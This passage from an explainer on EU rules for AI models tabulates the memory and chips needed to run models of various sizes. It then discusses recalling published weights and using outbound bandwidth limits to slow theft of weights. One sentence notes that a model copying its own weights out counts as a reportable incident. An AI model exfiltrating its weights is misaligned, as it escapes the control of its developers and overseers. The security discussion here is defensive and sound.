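| 7 billion parameters at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 1 | 28 seconds |
| 70 billion at 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 70 billion at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 19 minutes |
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 1.1 hours |
| 1 trillion at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4.4 hours |

The smallest model in the table would also fit on an ordinary laptop. This matters when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because the Commission can order a company to recall a model from the market but can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. A regulator has at least some chance of finding the organizations that can run a model requiring seven expensive chips, but practically no chance of finding everyone who can run one on a laptop. The chip counts are minimums, since processing long texts takes more memory and full retraining takes much more.

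The time it takes to copy a model's weights matters for security. The European Commission treats serious breaches as incidents that providers of systemic-risk models must report if someone takes the weights or the model copies them out itself. A developer can make such copying harder by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, 2,000 gigabytes would take 185 days to copy, giving security staff a long time to notice. A thief who could first convert the weights to 4 bits would need only 46 days, so the developer should set the limit based on the smallest version of the model that still works well.
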